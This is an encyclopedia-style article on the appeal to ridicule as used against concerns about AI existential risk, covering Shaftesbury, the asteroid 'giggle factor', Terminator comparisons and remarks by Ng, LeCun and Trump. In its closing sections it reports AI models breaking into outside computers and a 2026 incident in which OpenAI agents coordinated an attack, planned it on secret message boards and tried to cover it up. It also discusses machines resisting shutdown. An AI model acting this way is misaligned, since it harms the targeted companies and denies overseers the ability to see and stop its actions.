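# Appeal to ridicule: mocking the idea that AI could destroy humanity instead of rebutting it

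## What an appeal to ridicule is, and the old dispute over ridicule as a test of truth

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People who have studied the question disagree widely about how likely this is. The idea sounds strange to many people when they first hear it, so people joke about it, sometimes without offering any counterargument.

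An appeal to ridicule is an answer of that kind: someone rejects a claim because it looks laughable and gives no reason to think it false. Logicians class it among the informal fallacies, the errors that lie in an argument's content and not in its logical shape. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Claim X looks laughable.
2. Whatever looks laughable is false.
3. Therefore X is false.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. But speakers almost never state the second premise, and it is false, because anyone can make almost any true claim look silly with a little effort. A more careful speaker could weaken it to "what looks laughable is usually false". The argument is then a claim about probability, based on a mental shortcut called the absurdity heuristic, and is harder to dismiss.

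### How reference works define it

The fallacy is also called the horse laugh, a name at least as old as the eighteenth century. Hubert Marraud (2017), in *La argumentación por el ridículo. Instrucciones de uso*, quotes a piece from *The Lady's Magazine* of December 1792 on the uses of the horse laugh in coffee-house disputes. Its writer says that a well-timed one "will baffle the most solid argument". The writer seems to expect readers to know the term already, so it is probably older. "Appeal to ridicule" is more recent. CNRS's *Laughter and Seriousness*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, cites C. L. Hamblin's 1970 work on fallacies for that label and "appeal to mockery".

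Definitions differ on whether the mocker has to misrepresent the view. *Appeal to Ridicule*, on the reference site Logically Fallacious, describes misrepresentation and exaggeration as the usual method, and gives as an example the remark that evolution is the idea that humans come from pond scum. But its statement of the logical form requires misrepresentation, so on that version someone who states a view fairly and then laughs at it has committed no fallacy. Palomar College's teaching page *Appeal to Humor* requires a joke but no distortion. It defines the error as treating laughter as a sign that the joker is right, and classes merely calling a view "absurd" or "laughable" as abuse instead. The CNRS entry defines the appeal, strictly speaking, as a refutation that points to the unacceptable or laughable consequences of a proposition, which would put it close to a legitimate form of argument.

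The broader definition, which does not require distortion, is more useful for claims about AI. The statement that software might one day kill everyone can raise a smile even when the mocker quotes it word for word. A definition that required distortion would exclude such mockery and would barely distinguish the appeal to ridicule from the straw man.

Logically Fallacious also allows an exception for positions that are "worthy of ridicule", though it acknowledges that this is subjective. The exception is of little use, because the two sides usually disagree about whether the position deserves ridicule.

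### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Four other moves resemble an appeal to ridicule. Reductio ad absurdum is a valid form of argument that refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction or a plainly false consequence from it. A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view, attacked in place of the real one. A personal attack targets the speaker. Satire openly exaggerates to expose a folly, and may or may not contain an argument.

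Suppose someone claims that any machine that pursues a goal will resist being switched off. The replies below are invented.

| Move | Reply | What remains without the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to ridicule | "Next it will be asking for a pension." | Nothing that bears on goals or switches |
| Reductio ad absurdum | "A chess program pursues a goal, so it should resist when I close it. It never does." | The whole argument, which needed no joke |
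| Straw man | "So every machine secretly hates us? Mine has no feelings at all." | A reason to doubt that machines hate people, which nobody had asserted |
| Personal attack | "You would say that, with a book to sell." | A fact about the speaker |
| Satire | A sketch in which a chess computer barricades itself in a cupboard at closing time | The chess-program counterexample, if the audience works it out |

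The last column is a working test, which is to take out the joke, write down the premise that is left, and ask whether it is true and bears on the claim. The chess sketch is the silliest item in the table, but it passes because the defender now has to narrow the claim, perhaps to machines that can foresee the switch and do something about it.

Jan Albert van Laar's *Confrontation and Ridicule* (2008) discusses a Dutch researcher who objected to European rules that held up building work to protect a few nesting bank swallows. "We really don't have to give way to every house sparrow," the researcher said. Van Laar argues that a critic who ridicules an opinion declares it indefensible, replaces it with a reworked version that is supposed to be indefensible for the same reason, and invites a laugh. Here the premise is that bank swallows have no better claim to protection than house sparrows.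 The joke does give a reason, but that reason depends on leaving out the relevant fact that bank swallows are rare in the Netherlands, while house sparrows are very common.

A premise can also be true but not enough to establish the conclusion. Palomar College gives the example of Ronald Reagan's remark in 1980 that everyone in favor of abortion has already been born. The remark is true, but no conclusion about abortion follows from it until someone adds a further premise and defends it.

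### Ridicule as the counterpart of contradiction

In their 1958 treatise on argumentation, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca gave ridicule a much more respectable role, holding that it does in argument what contradiction does in formal proof. A geometer assumes a proposition, derives a contradiction from it, and concludes that the proposition is false. Outside mathematics, an arguer can seldom derive a strict contradiction, so they temporarily grant the opposing thesis and show that its consequences clash with something the audience already believes. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca define a claim as ridiculous when it conflicts, without justification, with an accepted opinion.

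According to Marraud, a person who asserts a statement can be ridiculous, but the statement itself cannot. The person is ridiculous when the statement's falsehood is plain to everyone, or should be. In an old anecdote that Marraud uses as an example, a woman whose lover catches her with another man denies everything and tells him that if he loved her, he would believe her over his own eyes. Calling an assertion ridiculous is therefore a stronger charge than calling it false, because it adds that the speaker should have known it was false. The speaker also loses credibility and may no longer be treated as a serious participant. Van Laar thinks that ridicule meant to exclude someone in this way always breaks the rules of reasonable discussion, while Marraud regards it as a fair sanction against people who flagrantly flout those rules.

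Ridicule of this kind can be perfectly sound. Marraud takes an example from Oliver Goldsmith's novel *The Vicar of Wakefield*. The vicar's wife sees no reason why her daughters should not marry great fortunes, given that two young ladies of their acquaintance have done so. The vicar replies that he sees no reason either, nor why Mr Simpkins should have won ten thousand pounds in the lottery while their own ticket won nothing. It is a good joke, and without the joke it is a good argument by analogy: another person's luck is no ground for expecting one's own. (Marraud reserves the term "appeal to ridicule" for attacks like this one, on an opponent's reasoning, and uses "reductio ad ridiculum" for attacks on the conclusion. Few other writers draw the line there.)

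The comparison with contradiction is weak in one respect, however, because a contradiction is a contradiction for every audience, while accepted opinion varies between audiences and changes over time. Someone caught in a contradiction has to give something up, but someone whose claim only conflicts with accepted opinion can argue that the opinion is mistaken. The words "without justification" in Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's definition allow this reply. By their definition, the charge of ridiculousness fails if the justification is good, and mocking the claim does not settle whether it is.

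Marraud adds that a debater may ignore a ridiculous thesis as long as nobody seriously maintains it. David Hume ridiculed William Wollaston's theory that wrong acts are wrong because they involve a kind of falsehood, but he also wrote a 741-word footnote to refute it. His excuse was that an author of some reputation had seriously affirmed the theory.

### Whether mockery persuades

Mockery may change minds even if it is a bad argument, but there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (2016). In late 2014 they recruited 813 Hungarians from an internet panel and played them a four-and-a-half-minute recording of a conspiracy theory in which Jews, bankers and the European Union exploit Hungary. Participants rated their agreement with eight statements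 from the recording. Each then heard one of four other recordings, chosen at random: a rational rebuttal with figures, a reply that derided people who believe such things, a plea for empathy with the accused groups, or a weather forecast. Afterwards they rated the same statements again. The analysis covers the 709 people who listened to the end.

The effect sizes below are values of Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 counts as small.

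| Recording | Fall in belief within the group | Difference from the weather-forecast group afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.13 | 0.27 (p = 0.011) |
| Ridiculing | 0.11 | 0.20 (p = 0.059) |
| Empathetic | 0.05, not significant | 0.10 (p = 0.333) |
| Weather forecast | No significant change | – |

Ridicule worked nearly as well as rational argument, but both had small effects. Across all four groups, the average score fell from 45.15 to 43.28 on a scale from 8 to 88. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of mockery, because the ridiculing script made fun of the same logical flaws that the rational script covered, and so told listeners some of what was wrong with the theory. It also mocked believers, bringing up people who believe in Lizard Men, which makes it partly a personal attack. Orosz and colleagues measured only the immediate effect.

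Indirect evidence suggests that the reasons matter more than the tone. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. In most conditions an AI model argued against the belief, and the researchers varied one feature of the exchange at a time. The effect on belief survived when they announced the AI's persuasive aim, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the replies. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. No condition used mockery, so applying this result to the Hungarian recording is a guess, though it seems a reasonable one.

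*‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of people who had left conspiracy communities, concludes that mockery is ineffective at debunking and may put believers on the defensive. This need not conflict with the more favorable Hungarian result, since the former believers had once been deeply committed, while the Hungarian sample was a cross-section of internet users.

All of this research targeted beliefs that the researchers wanted to reduce. None measured whether the same mockery would lead people to give up a true belief, which is what most worried Shaftesbury's eighteenth-century critics.

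### Shaftesbury and the test of ridicule

Anthony Ashley Cooper, third Earl of Shaftesbury (1671–1713), was an English philosopher who supported religious toleration. His *Letter Concerning Enthusiasm* (1708) recommended good humour over persecution as a remedy for religious fanaticism, then usually called "enthusiasm". He asks why people are "so afraid to stand the Test of Ridicule", in a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Shaftesbury on the True Test of Bravery*. He answers those who say their subjects are too grave for ridicule that we should first find out whether they really are, because a thing can seem weighty to us and be ridiculous in its own nature.

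Shaftesbury's *An Essay on the Freedom of Wit and Humour* (1709) extends the argument to everyone's opinions. Shaftesbury observes that zealots are eager to test any views by ridicule except their own. He argues that truth can bear every light, including ridicule, so an opinion that can be shown only in a certain light is questionable. He also borrows from the ancient orator Gorgias the rule that humour and seriousness should test each other. Amir (2016), in *Shaftesbury as a Popperian*, quotes the original wording, in which "a jest which would not bear serious examination was certainly false wit".

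Müller shows in *Ridentem dicere verum quid vetat* that Shaftesbury meant this freedom to ridicule mainly for a private club of gentlemen who knew one another well, and that he did not want anyone to laugh at the general public to its face. An early test of these principles came when the clergyman Henry Sacheverell mocked Whig ideas of toleration in a sermon at St Paul's Cathedral. Shaftesbury supported the effort to silence Sacheverell through impeachment, according to *Sociability, Censorship and the Limits of Ridicule from Shaftesbury to Hutcheson* (2021).

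The phrase "ridicule, the test of truth" is attributed to Shaftesbury but appears nowhere in his collected works. In *Shaftesbury and the Test of Truth*, Aldridge (1945) traces the wording to the philosopher George Berkeley and names the clergyman John Brown, writing in 1751, as the first to state that Shaftesbury had advocated the doctrine. It is doubtful that Brown was first, because Amir cites a writer named Ibbott who was already presenting ridicule as Shaftesbury's "only infallible test of truth" in 1727. Shaftesbury also came closer to the slogan than Aldridge's account suggests, since Amir points to an index entry in the 1712 edition that calls ridicule a "Criterion to Truth". Still, this criterion was weaker than an infallible test because sober examination could overrule it.

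The critics' favorite example was Socrates, whom the comic poet Aristophanes had mocked on stage. Berkeley used it to show that people in a fit of laughter may applaud ridicule that they find contemptible once they have calmed down. The clergyman William Warburton went further and blamed the ridicule for Socrates' later execution by the Athenians. Jeremiah Dyson replied in 1744 that Socrates was accused twenty years after the play, and that the audience had disliked the mockery. Dyson may be right about the history, but Berkeley's argument depends only on the audience having applauded.

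Dyson was defending a friend, the poet Mark Akenside, whose *The Pleasures of Imagination* had taken Shaftesbury's side. Akenside asked whether anything just and becoming could be ridiculous, and traced the ridiculous to an inconsistency, in which something presented as worthy of esteem turns out to have a worthless or deformed side. The 1815 Encyclopaedia Britannica reproduces his definition, which allows that the inconsistency may lie in the object or only "in the apprehension of the person". In the second case, the laughter can be a sign of the person's own confusion.

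Brown's objection is the most damaging. He argued that every religious sect, and unbelievers too, had successfully used ridicule to defend their own tenets and make their rivals' contemptible. Because those tenets contradict one another, ridicule must have supported much error, and Brown called it one of the most powerful engines for doing so. The painter Allan Ramsay replied in 1753 that ridicule is a weapon for attacking doctrines and nobody expects it to support them, just as a warship firing on another does not hope to mend its own rigging. This does not answer Brown, because a weapon that brings down both true and false doctrines cannot show which are true.

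Aldridge suggests that Shaftesbury would have denied Brown's premise and insisted that ridicule works only against real error. Amir explains that Shaftesbury could believe this because he saw reality as a harmonious whole, so that whatever is false is out of harmony with it and therefore ridiculous. Brown's argument stands unless one accepts this view, and Amir concedes that accepting it amounts to a religious faith that many readers will not share.

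A more modest claim is still sound. Solemnity can protect a bad idea from questions, and permission to joke removes that protection. People with good reasons for an opinion can give them when the laughter stops. The joking has to be fair, however, and the essayist Joseph Addison complained that people generally used ridicule to laugh others out of virtue and good sense. The poet William Whitehead warned of the danger in a 1743 verse, writing that "drawn like error, truth may cheat the fight".

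Akenside championed ridicule, but according to Aldridge he denied that it has anything to do with speculative truth, meaning truth about how things are as opposed to what is fitting in conduct. Whether AI could cause human extinction is a question about how things are, so Akenside would not have let a joke decide it. He would have accepted ridicule of the self-importance of a prophet of doom or a complacent expert.

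## The giggle factor and the comparison with "The Terminator"

Scientists who study asteroid impacts call a subject's tendency to provoke laughter the "giggle factor." It discourages funding, and it can hold back research even when no one has rejected a claim, because people would rather not work on something their colleagues find funny.

The philosopher Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, explains how the effect sustains itself. Researchers who approach a ridiculed subject with an open mind risk ridicule themselves, so most stay away. Those who remain already have a bad reputation, so outsiders discount their evidence. Price calls this a reputation trap. A subject can stay in it whether or not its claims are true, because hardly any reputable researchers check them.

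One of Price's examples is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who were ridiculed for discovering that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers and later won a Nobel Prize. But Price's main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can occur near room temperature, which most physicists doubt. Price also admits that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. The argument for investigating them anyway is that studying a possibility that turns out to be harmless wastes some time and money, while dismissing one that turns out to be catastrophic could be far worse.

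### Asteroids as a precedent

Asteroid impacts make a good test case because astronomers can estimate how often they happen and compare the ridicule with the size of the danger. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), the astronomer Clark Chapman puts the odds of an impact by an object more than 1 km wide at about 1 in 1,000 per century. Somewhat larger objects could threaten civilization. A Harvard astronomer warned of such collisions in 1941, and by 1990 the statistics were solid.

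People laughed anyway. When US Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroid impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and humorists mocked him. In 1992 weapons scientists, including the nuclear physicist Edward Teller, met astronomers at Los Alamos to discuss how to stop an incoming asteroid. The organizers kept reporters out, and some participants proposed using antimatter. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

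In 1993 NASA sent Congress brief reports on two studies that Congress had requested, but it printed few copies and issued no press releases. Chapman blames this partly on the giggle factor and partly on the controversy over Teller's plans, which included practicing with a bomb on a real asteroid. Another reason was that the NASA official in charge thought the work competed with basic science for money.

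In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark spots as large as Earth. Lindley Johnson, then an Air Force officer and later NASA's first planetary defense officer, had published a paper on deflecting asteroids earlier that year. In Smithsonian magazine's *Defenders of the Planet*, Johnson recalls that the idea of an impact on Earth "had a bit of a giggle factor" at the time, and that many people stopped scoffing because of the comet.

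Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often as the Earth, so the comet gave astronomers little reason to revise their estimates for the Earth. If the laughter faded while the estimates stayed about the same, it had never depended on them. But most of the people laughing had probably never seen the estimates, and for them the comet was news because it proved that such collisions still happen.

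More respect did not bring more money right away. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Impact on Jupiter Has Few Reverberations* quoted a NASA scientist's guess that the search effort was half what it had been when the comet struck. One leading search team had laid off two of its eight members. In August 1995 NASA forwarded to Congress a plan for a ten-year search costing about $60 million but advised against starting it because of budget pressure.

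In 1998, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km wide within ten years. That spring, a mistaken announcement of a possible impact in 2028 made headlines around the world, and two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out over the summer. NASA met the target in 2011, about three years late. In 2005, Congress added a second target, 90% of objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020, but provided no money for it.

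NASA's planetary defense budget became large only after 2010. Dreier (2019) argues in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that the case for searching for asteroids was no stronger then than in 2005, and that the increase had political causes. A scientific report in early 2010 helped, but NASA also wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and had to find a suitable one.

| Year | US federal spending on asteroid searches | Source |
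|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Under $1 million | Los Angeles Times |
| 1998 | About $1.4 million to $1.8 million | Chapman |
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Dreier |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Dreier |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Dreier |
| 2019 | $59 million, plus $98 million for a deflection test | Dreier |

NASA carried out the deflection test in 2022 and changed an asteroid's orbit, but it missed its 2020 target for finding 140-meter objects. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that about 45% of them had been found by April 2025. A space telescope designed to complete the search is due to launch in 2028 and will need 10 to 12 years. Although hardly anyone still ridiculed the asteroid threat by May 2025, the office responsible had one full-time civil servant overseeing it.

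People who worry about AI sometimes cite asteroids as a precedent. The comparison supports the claim that laughter is a poor guide to the size of a risk, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is large. Astronomers could count craters and track orbits, but nobody has an equivalent record for AI.

### The same stigma in AI

In 2012, Price was planning Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price remarked that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey" to other people. Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered. They decided to use Cambridge's reputation, and their own, to counter that impression. Neither prestige nor ridicule shows whether a claim is true, but prestige can get people to consider the arguments.

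Press reports joked about the center. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and ended by saying that the center would open the next year, "survival of the human race permitting". The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said the center planned "(believe it or not)" to study a robot takeover. In *Robot uprising to be studied*, newspaper columnist Steven Hill accepted three of the dangers on the center's list as perfectly reasonable but wondered whether the one involving machines was "batshit crazy". The same professors proposed to study all of them, so Hill's joke was about the subject rather than the people.

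A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics collected the headlines, including one that announced a "Terminator centre", and tried to explain them. People quickly judge from surface features whether a message deserves thought, a habit the post calls the silliness heuristic. A message may seem silly because it sounds false, would lead to nothing useful, is associated with low-status people, or is politically unacceptable. Only the first reason concerns truth, and even then people usually go by what the message resembles instead of estimating how likely it is.

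The post concedes that the habit filters out a lot of nonsense. Most people would refuse to fund research on the risk of summoning demons, and they would be right. But the habit relies on past experience, so it is least reliable for unprecedented technology. According to the post, the press also reinforces it. Editors illustrate stories about dangerous machines with the best-known example, the Terminator, other outlets copy them, and readers and journalists form their idea of the subject from these pictures. The post says that red-eyed robot heads "invariably" accompanied the headlines, but this is an impression from a handful of stories, not a count.

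The stigma also affected people inside the field. David Krueger, an AI researcher, begins *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay in *New Scientist*, with a White House press conference at which the press secretary could not help laughing at a question about whether AI might kill everyone. Krueger had once assumed that colleagues had good reasons for not worrying about extinction, but concluded after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question, researchers called them ignorant and their worries science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

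Krueger's account is one researcher's experience, not a survey. Part of the history Krueger describes was also a reasonable ground for doubt, because AI researchers had repeatedly promised human-level machines and failed to deliver them. That record gives some reason to discount the next promise, though the reason weakens as the machines improve.

By 2026 much of the official stigma had gone. According to *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), an AFP report published by RTL Today, the UN Security Council was preparing in September to discuss AI, and King Charles III was about to host the leading AI companies. But the subject can still draw laughter from the public. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the blogger Alex Wennerberg describes asking, at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, why activists who fear extinction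 and activists who oppose data centers have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed, but this was only one audience, and probably a sceptical one, given the speaker.

Wennerberg's explanation is about how safety researchers talk and has little to do with films. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Most people who believed that would be frantic, Wennerberg writes, but safety researchers discuss it in a calm, clinical tone, so listeners doubt that they mean it. The Practical Ethics post considered blandness as a defense against ridicule and warned that a bland message would not make anyone care. If Wennerberg is right, a calm tone can also make the speaker less believable, though it doesn't affect whether the estimate is correct.

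### The science-fiction dismissal

Many jokes about AI risk refer to *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, in which a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity. Written out as an argument, the dismissal runs:

1. The scenario resembles the plot of a film.
2. Film plots are invented.
3. Therefore the scenario will not happen.

Both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because something a writer made up can also happen. The argument needs another premise, that nothing resembling an invented story ever happens, and asteroids are a counterexample. The asteroid in *Armageddon* is the size of Texas, and Chapman calls the film preposterous in almost every respect, but real asteroids do hit the Earth. NASA's first search committee took its name, Spaceguard, from a 1973 story by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke.

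Critics sometimes suggest that worried people got the idea from films, though where a person got an idea does not settle whether it is true. The cryptographer Matthew Green complained in 2023 that part of the AI safety community consisted of "people who saw Terminator too many times". The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, replied that history offers very few examples of a new technology threatening the whole world, so experts and the public both turn to vivid examples from fiction.

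The blog post *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk* responds to Robinson, a left-wing writer who dismissed the risk because it sounded like science fiction. The post argues that the same reasoning would dismiss nuclear war, and that any prediction about the future will sound like science fiction. The second claim is an exaggeration, since the prediction that people will still be paying taxes in 2060 doesn't sound like science fiction. The post also calls Robinson's reasoning "utterly laughable" and his view "idiotic", which adds nothing to its case.

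Mockery often comes mixed with argument. *Artificial intelligence is silly*, a column by Matthew Walther in The Week, makes fun of a "ludicrous Terminator scenario" and asks to see a computer that can "poop in a bath tub". But Walther also argues that AI systems are good only at the narrow tasks people program them to do, and that talk of an apocalypse distracts from the harm automation is already doing. The argument about narrow tasks was a real reason for doubt when Walther wrote the column, but it is weaker now that a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. The complaint about distraction still deserves consideration, but it concerns priorities and does not make the scenario less likely.

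### A better version of the argument

The journalist Timothy B. Lee offers a better version of the dismissal in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI in 2024. Lee thinks it silly to reject a forecast merely because it sounds like science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. He is suspicious of forecasts that depend on particular plot devices, because screenwriters choose those devices to make a good story and real events seldom follow them.

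Lee's model is *The Imitation Game*, a film about the British codebreaker Alan Turing. In the film, Turing has a sudden insight in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German code within minutes, with a team of about six. In reality the codebreakers refined their methods over months, and thousands of people worked at the site. Lee finds three similar simplifications in forecasts of AI catastrophe:

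- **A single turning point.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that improves itself to superintelligence, perhaps within days. Lee expects gradual change, because AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones and still need hundreds of people.
- **A single main character.** Bostrom's AI takes over the world alone. Lee expects many copies working for different customers, who could use theirs for defense.
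- **Human-like motives.** Lee suspects that people imagine AI systems as ambitious characters, when most are tools without long-term plans.

This argument is much better than the original because each point gives a reason to think that part of the forecast is unlikely. But it applies only to forecasts that depend on the device in question. Lee acknowledges that other writers expect humans to lose control gradually to billions of AI systems, a story with no turning point or main character. Lee's only argument against those writers is the point about motives, which is the part of the article that has dated most. Lee argues that people would have no reason to give an AI system the power to hack into someone else's data center, but in 2026 AI models broke into outside computers during tests.

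Films also understate the danger for the sake of drama, because audiences want a fight that humans can win. Anyone who takes Lee's advice should be equally suspicious of a forecast in which people notice the danger just in time and stop it.

### Whether to accept the comparison

Many people who worry about AI hate the comparison. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and called the idea of robots that come to loathe humanity "ridiculous". In a 2018 interview the writer Sam Harris called it a straw man, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. They say the concern is about systems that pursue some other goal and remove people who get in the way, and that nobody serious expects machines to become spontaneously malicious.

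A blogger writing as skluug, who collected these quotations, replies that Skynet has no hatred either. In the first film it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back when its operators try to switch it off. This is close to instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. In skluug's view, the serious concern and the film both rest on the premises that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Denying the resemblance is therefore misleading, skluug argues, and it also doesn't work, because much of what people find silly in the film is the idea of a machine exterminating humanity, which is what the speaker is about to warn them of.

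On motive, skluug is right and the critics have misremembered the film. But the film is a poor guide to almost everything else. It puts the danger in humanoid bodies, which could lead someone to think that banning armed robots would remove it. It also shows a roughly even war, whereas, as skluug says, if the machines were far cleverer than people, the reality would be "worse than Terminator". A speaker asked about the film can say which parts are accurate, but that takes a minute or two, and someone who is already laughing may not listen that long.

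Surveys suggest that the imagery has less effect than either side supposes. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter observe in Good Authority that campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" to attract attention. But Carpenter reports survey evidence that the name makes no difference to support for the campaign, because people fear such weapons with or without it. In a 2020 University of Delaware survey, science-fiction viewers were more favorable toward developing AI than non-viewers, 55% of whom were in favor. That may only mean that people who like technology also like films about it. Neither result shows whether a reference to *The Terminator* makes extinction seem more ridiculous or more real.

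### Marching robots

On September 14, 2026, US President Donald Trump used the same imagery in a series of social media posts. He dismissed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity as a hoax, and described it as a belief that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" to kill everyone. The same day, he telephoned a technology conference and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", according to *"I am the Hoax Buster": Trump's war on AI doomers gets personal* (Basu, 2026).

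The marching robots in Trump's description were a straw man, because none of the warnings that AFP reported that week involved them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had echoed the call. Microsoft had said in a published code of conduct that AI should stay under human control. Trump was right that some people in the industry believe AI might destroy the world, as Hubinger's estimate shows, but adding the robots made that belief easier to laugh at.

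Trump also gave reasons, but they do not show that the danger is unreal. One was that the United States must not lose a race with China, which is an argument about the consequences of slowing down. He also asked why AI companies would want regulation that would bankrupt them. The question is fair, but it counts against the claim that the danger is a hoax, since people do not usually invent a danger when doing so would ruin them. A defender of Trump could answer that the companies expect the rules to hurt their rivals more.

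The president's tone later softened. In early November, Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

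## Jokes and insulting labels in the argument over AI risk

Two of the best-known put-downs of AI risk came from leading AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Both men also gave reasons.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to Baidu, the Chinese search company. He made his remark in an interview with the media company Fusion in late February 2015, judging by the repost in Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015). In the full text, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng says he does not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he does not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes a shorter version from a San Francisco conference in March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying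 about overpopulation on Mars."

Besides making the joke, Ng argued for his view in the interview. He thought that dangerous AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. He cited machine translation as evidence. The best systems had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

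The best-known reply came in 2019 from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start working on a danger depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. He also thought Ng's comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. Russell instead compared AI development to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

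Russell's version is also a joke, but it contains an argument that people are building AI while neglecting its dangers. His asteroid analogy is a less convincing answer to Ng's point about productive work, because engineers know what an asteroid is, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI would look like. Ng's complaint was fair at the time, but it is weaker now that researchers have misbehaving systems to study.

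Ng's premise that the danger is far off has held up less well. AI models now solve open problems in mathematics and have broken into other companies' computers. This doesn't tell us when AI could overpower humanity, but "hundreds of years" is no longer a safe assumption. In 2023, after a public statement called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, Ng published a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* and asked for a conversation about realistic risks. He wrote it before any of the current systems existed, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks in 2026.

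### "Preposterously ridiculous"

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now warn about AI. At a Meta press event in Paris on June 13, 2023, LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* adds that he was speaking to the BBC. The headline of Kahn (2023), *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, applied his criticism of the idea to the people who hold it.

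The phrase is not an argument, but LeCun gave several arguments alongside it. He agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He said the fear of a takeover projects human nature onto machines. He also said that an AI will run in a data center with an off switch, and that people will not build a design if they realize it is unsafe. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented turbojets yet, he said, and engineers later made them extremely reliable.

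Russell had already answered the first two points in 2019, arguing in effect that instrumental convergence requires no human survival instinct and that a superintelligent machine would foresee any attempt to switch it off. The turbojet comparison is weak because engineers could learn from crashes, whereas people who fear extinction think humanity might not survive the first serious AI failure.

Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated a 2026 attack on the technology company Hugging Face, planned it on secret message boards they had built, and tried to cover it up. The agents showed no superhuman intelligence and left tens of thousands of messages behind, so the attack doesn't show that an off switch would fail against them. But an off switch is useful only if people know when to use it. OpenAI disclosed the attack in late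 July, and the public didn't learn its full scale until late August.

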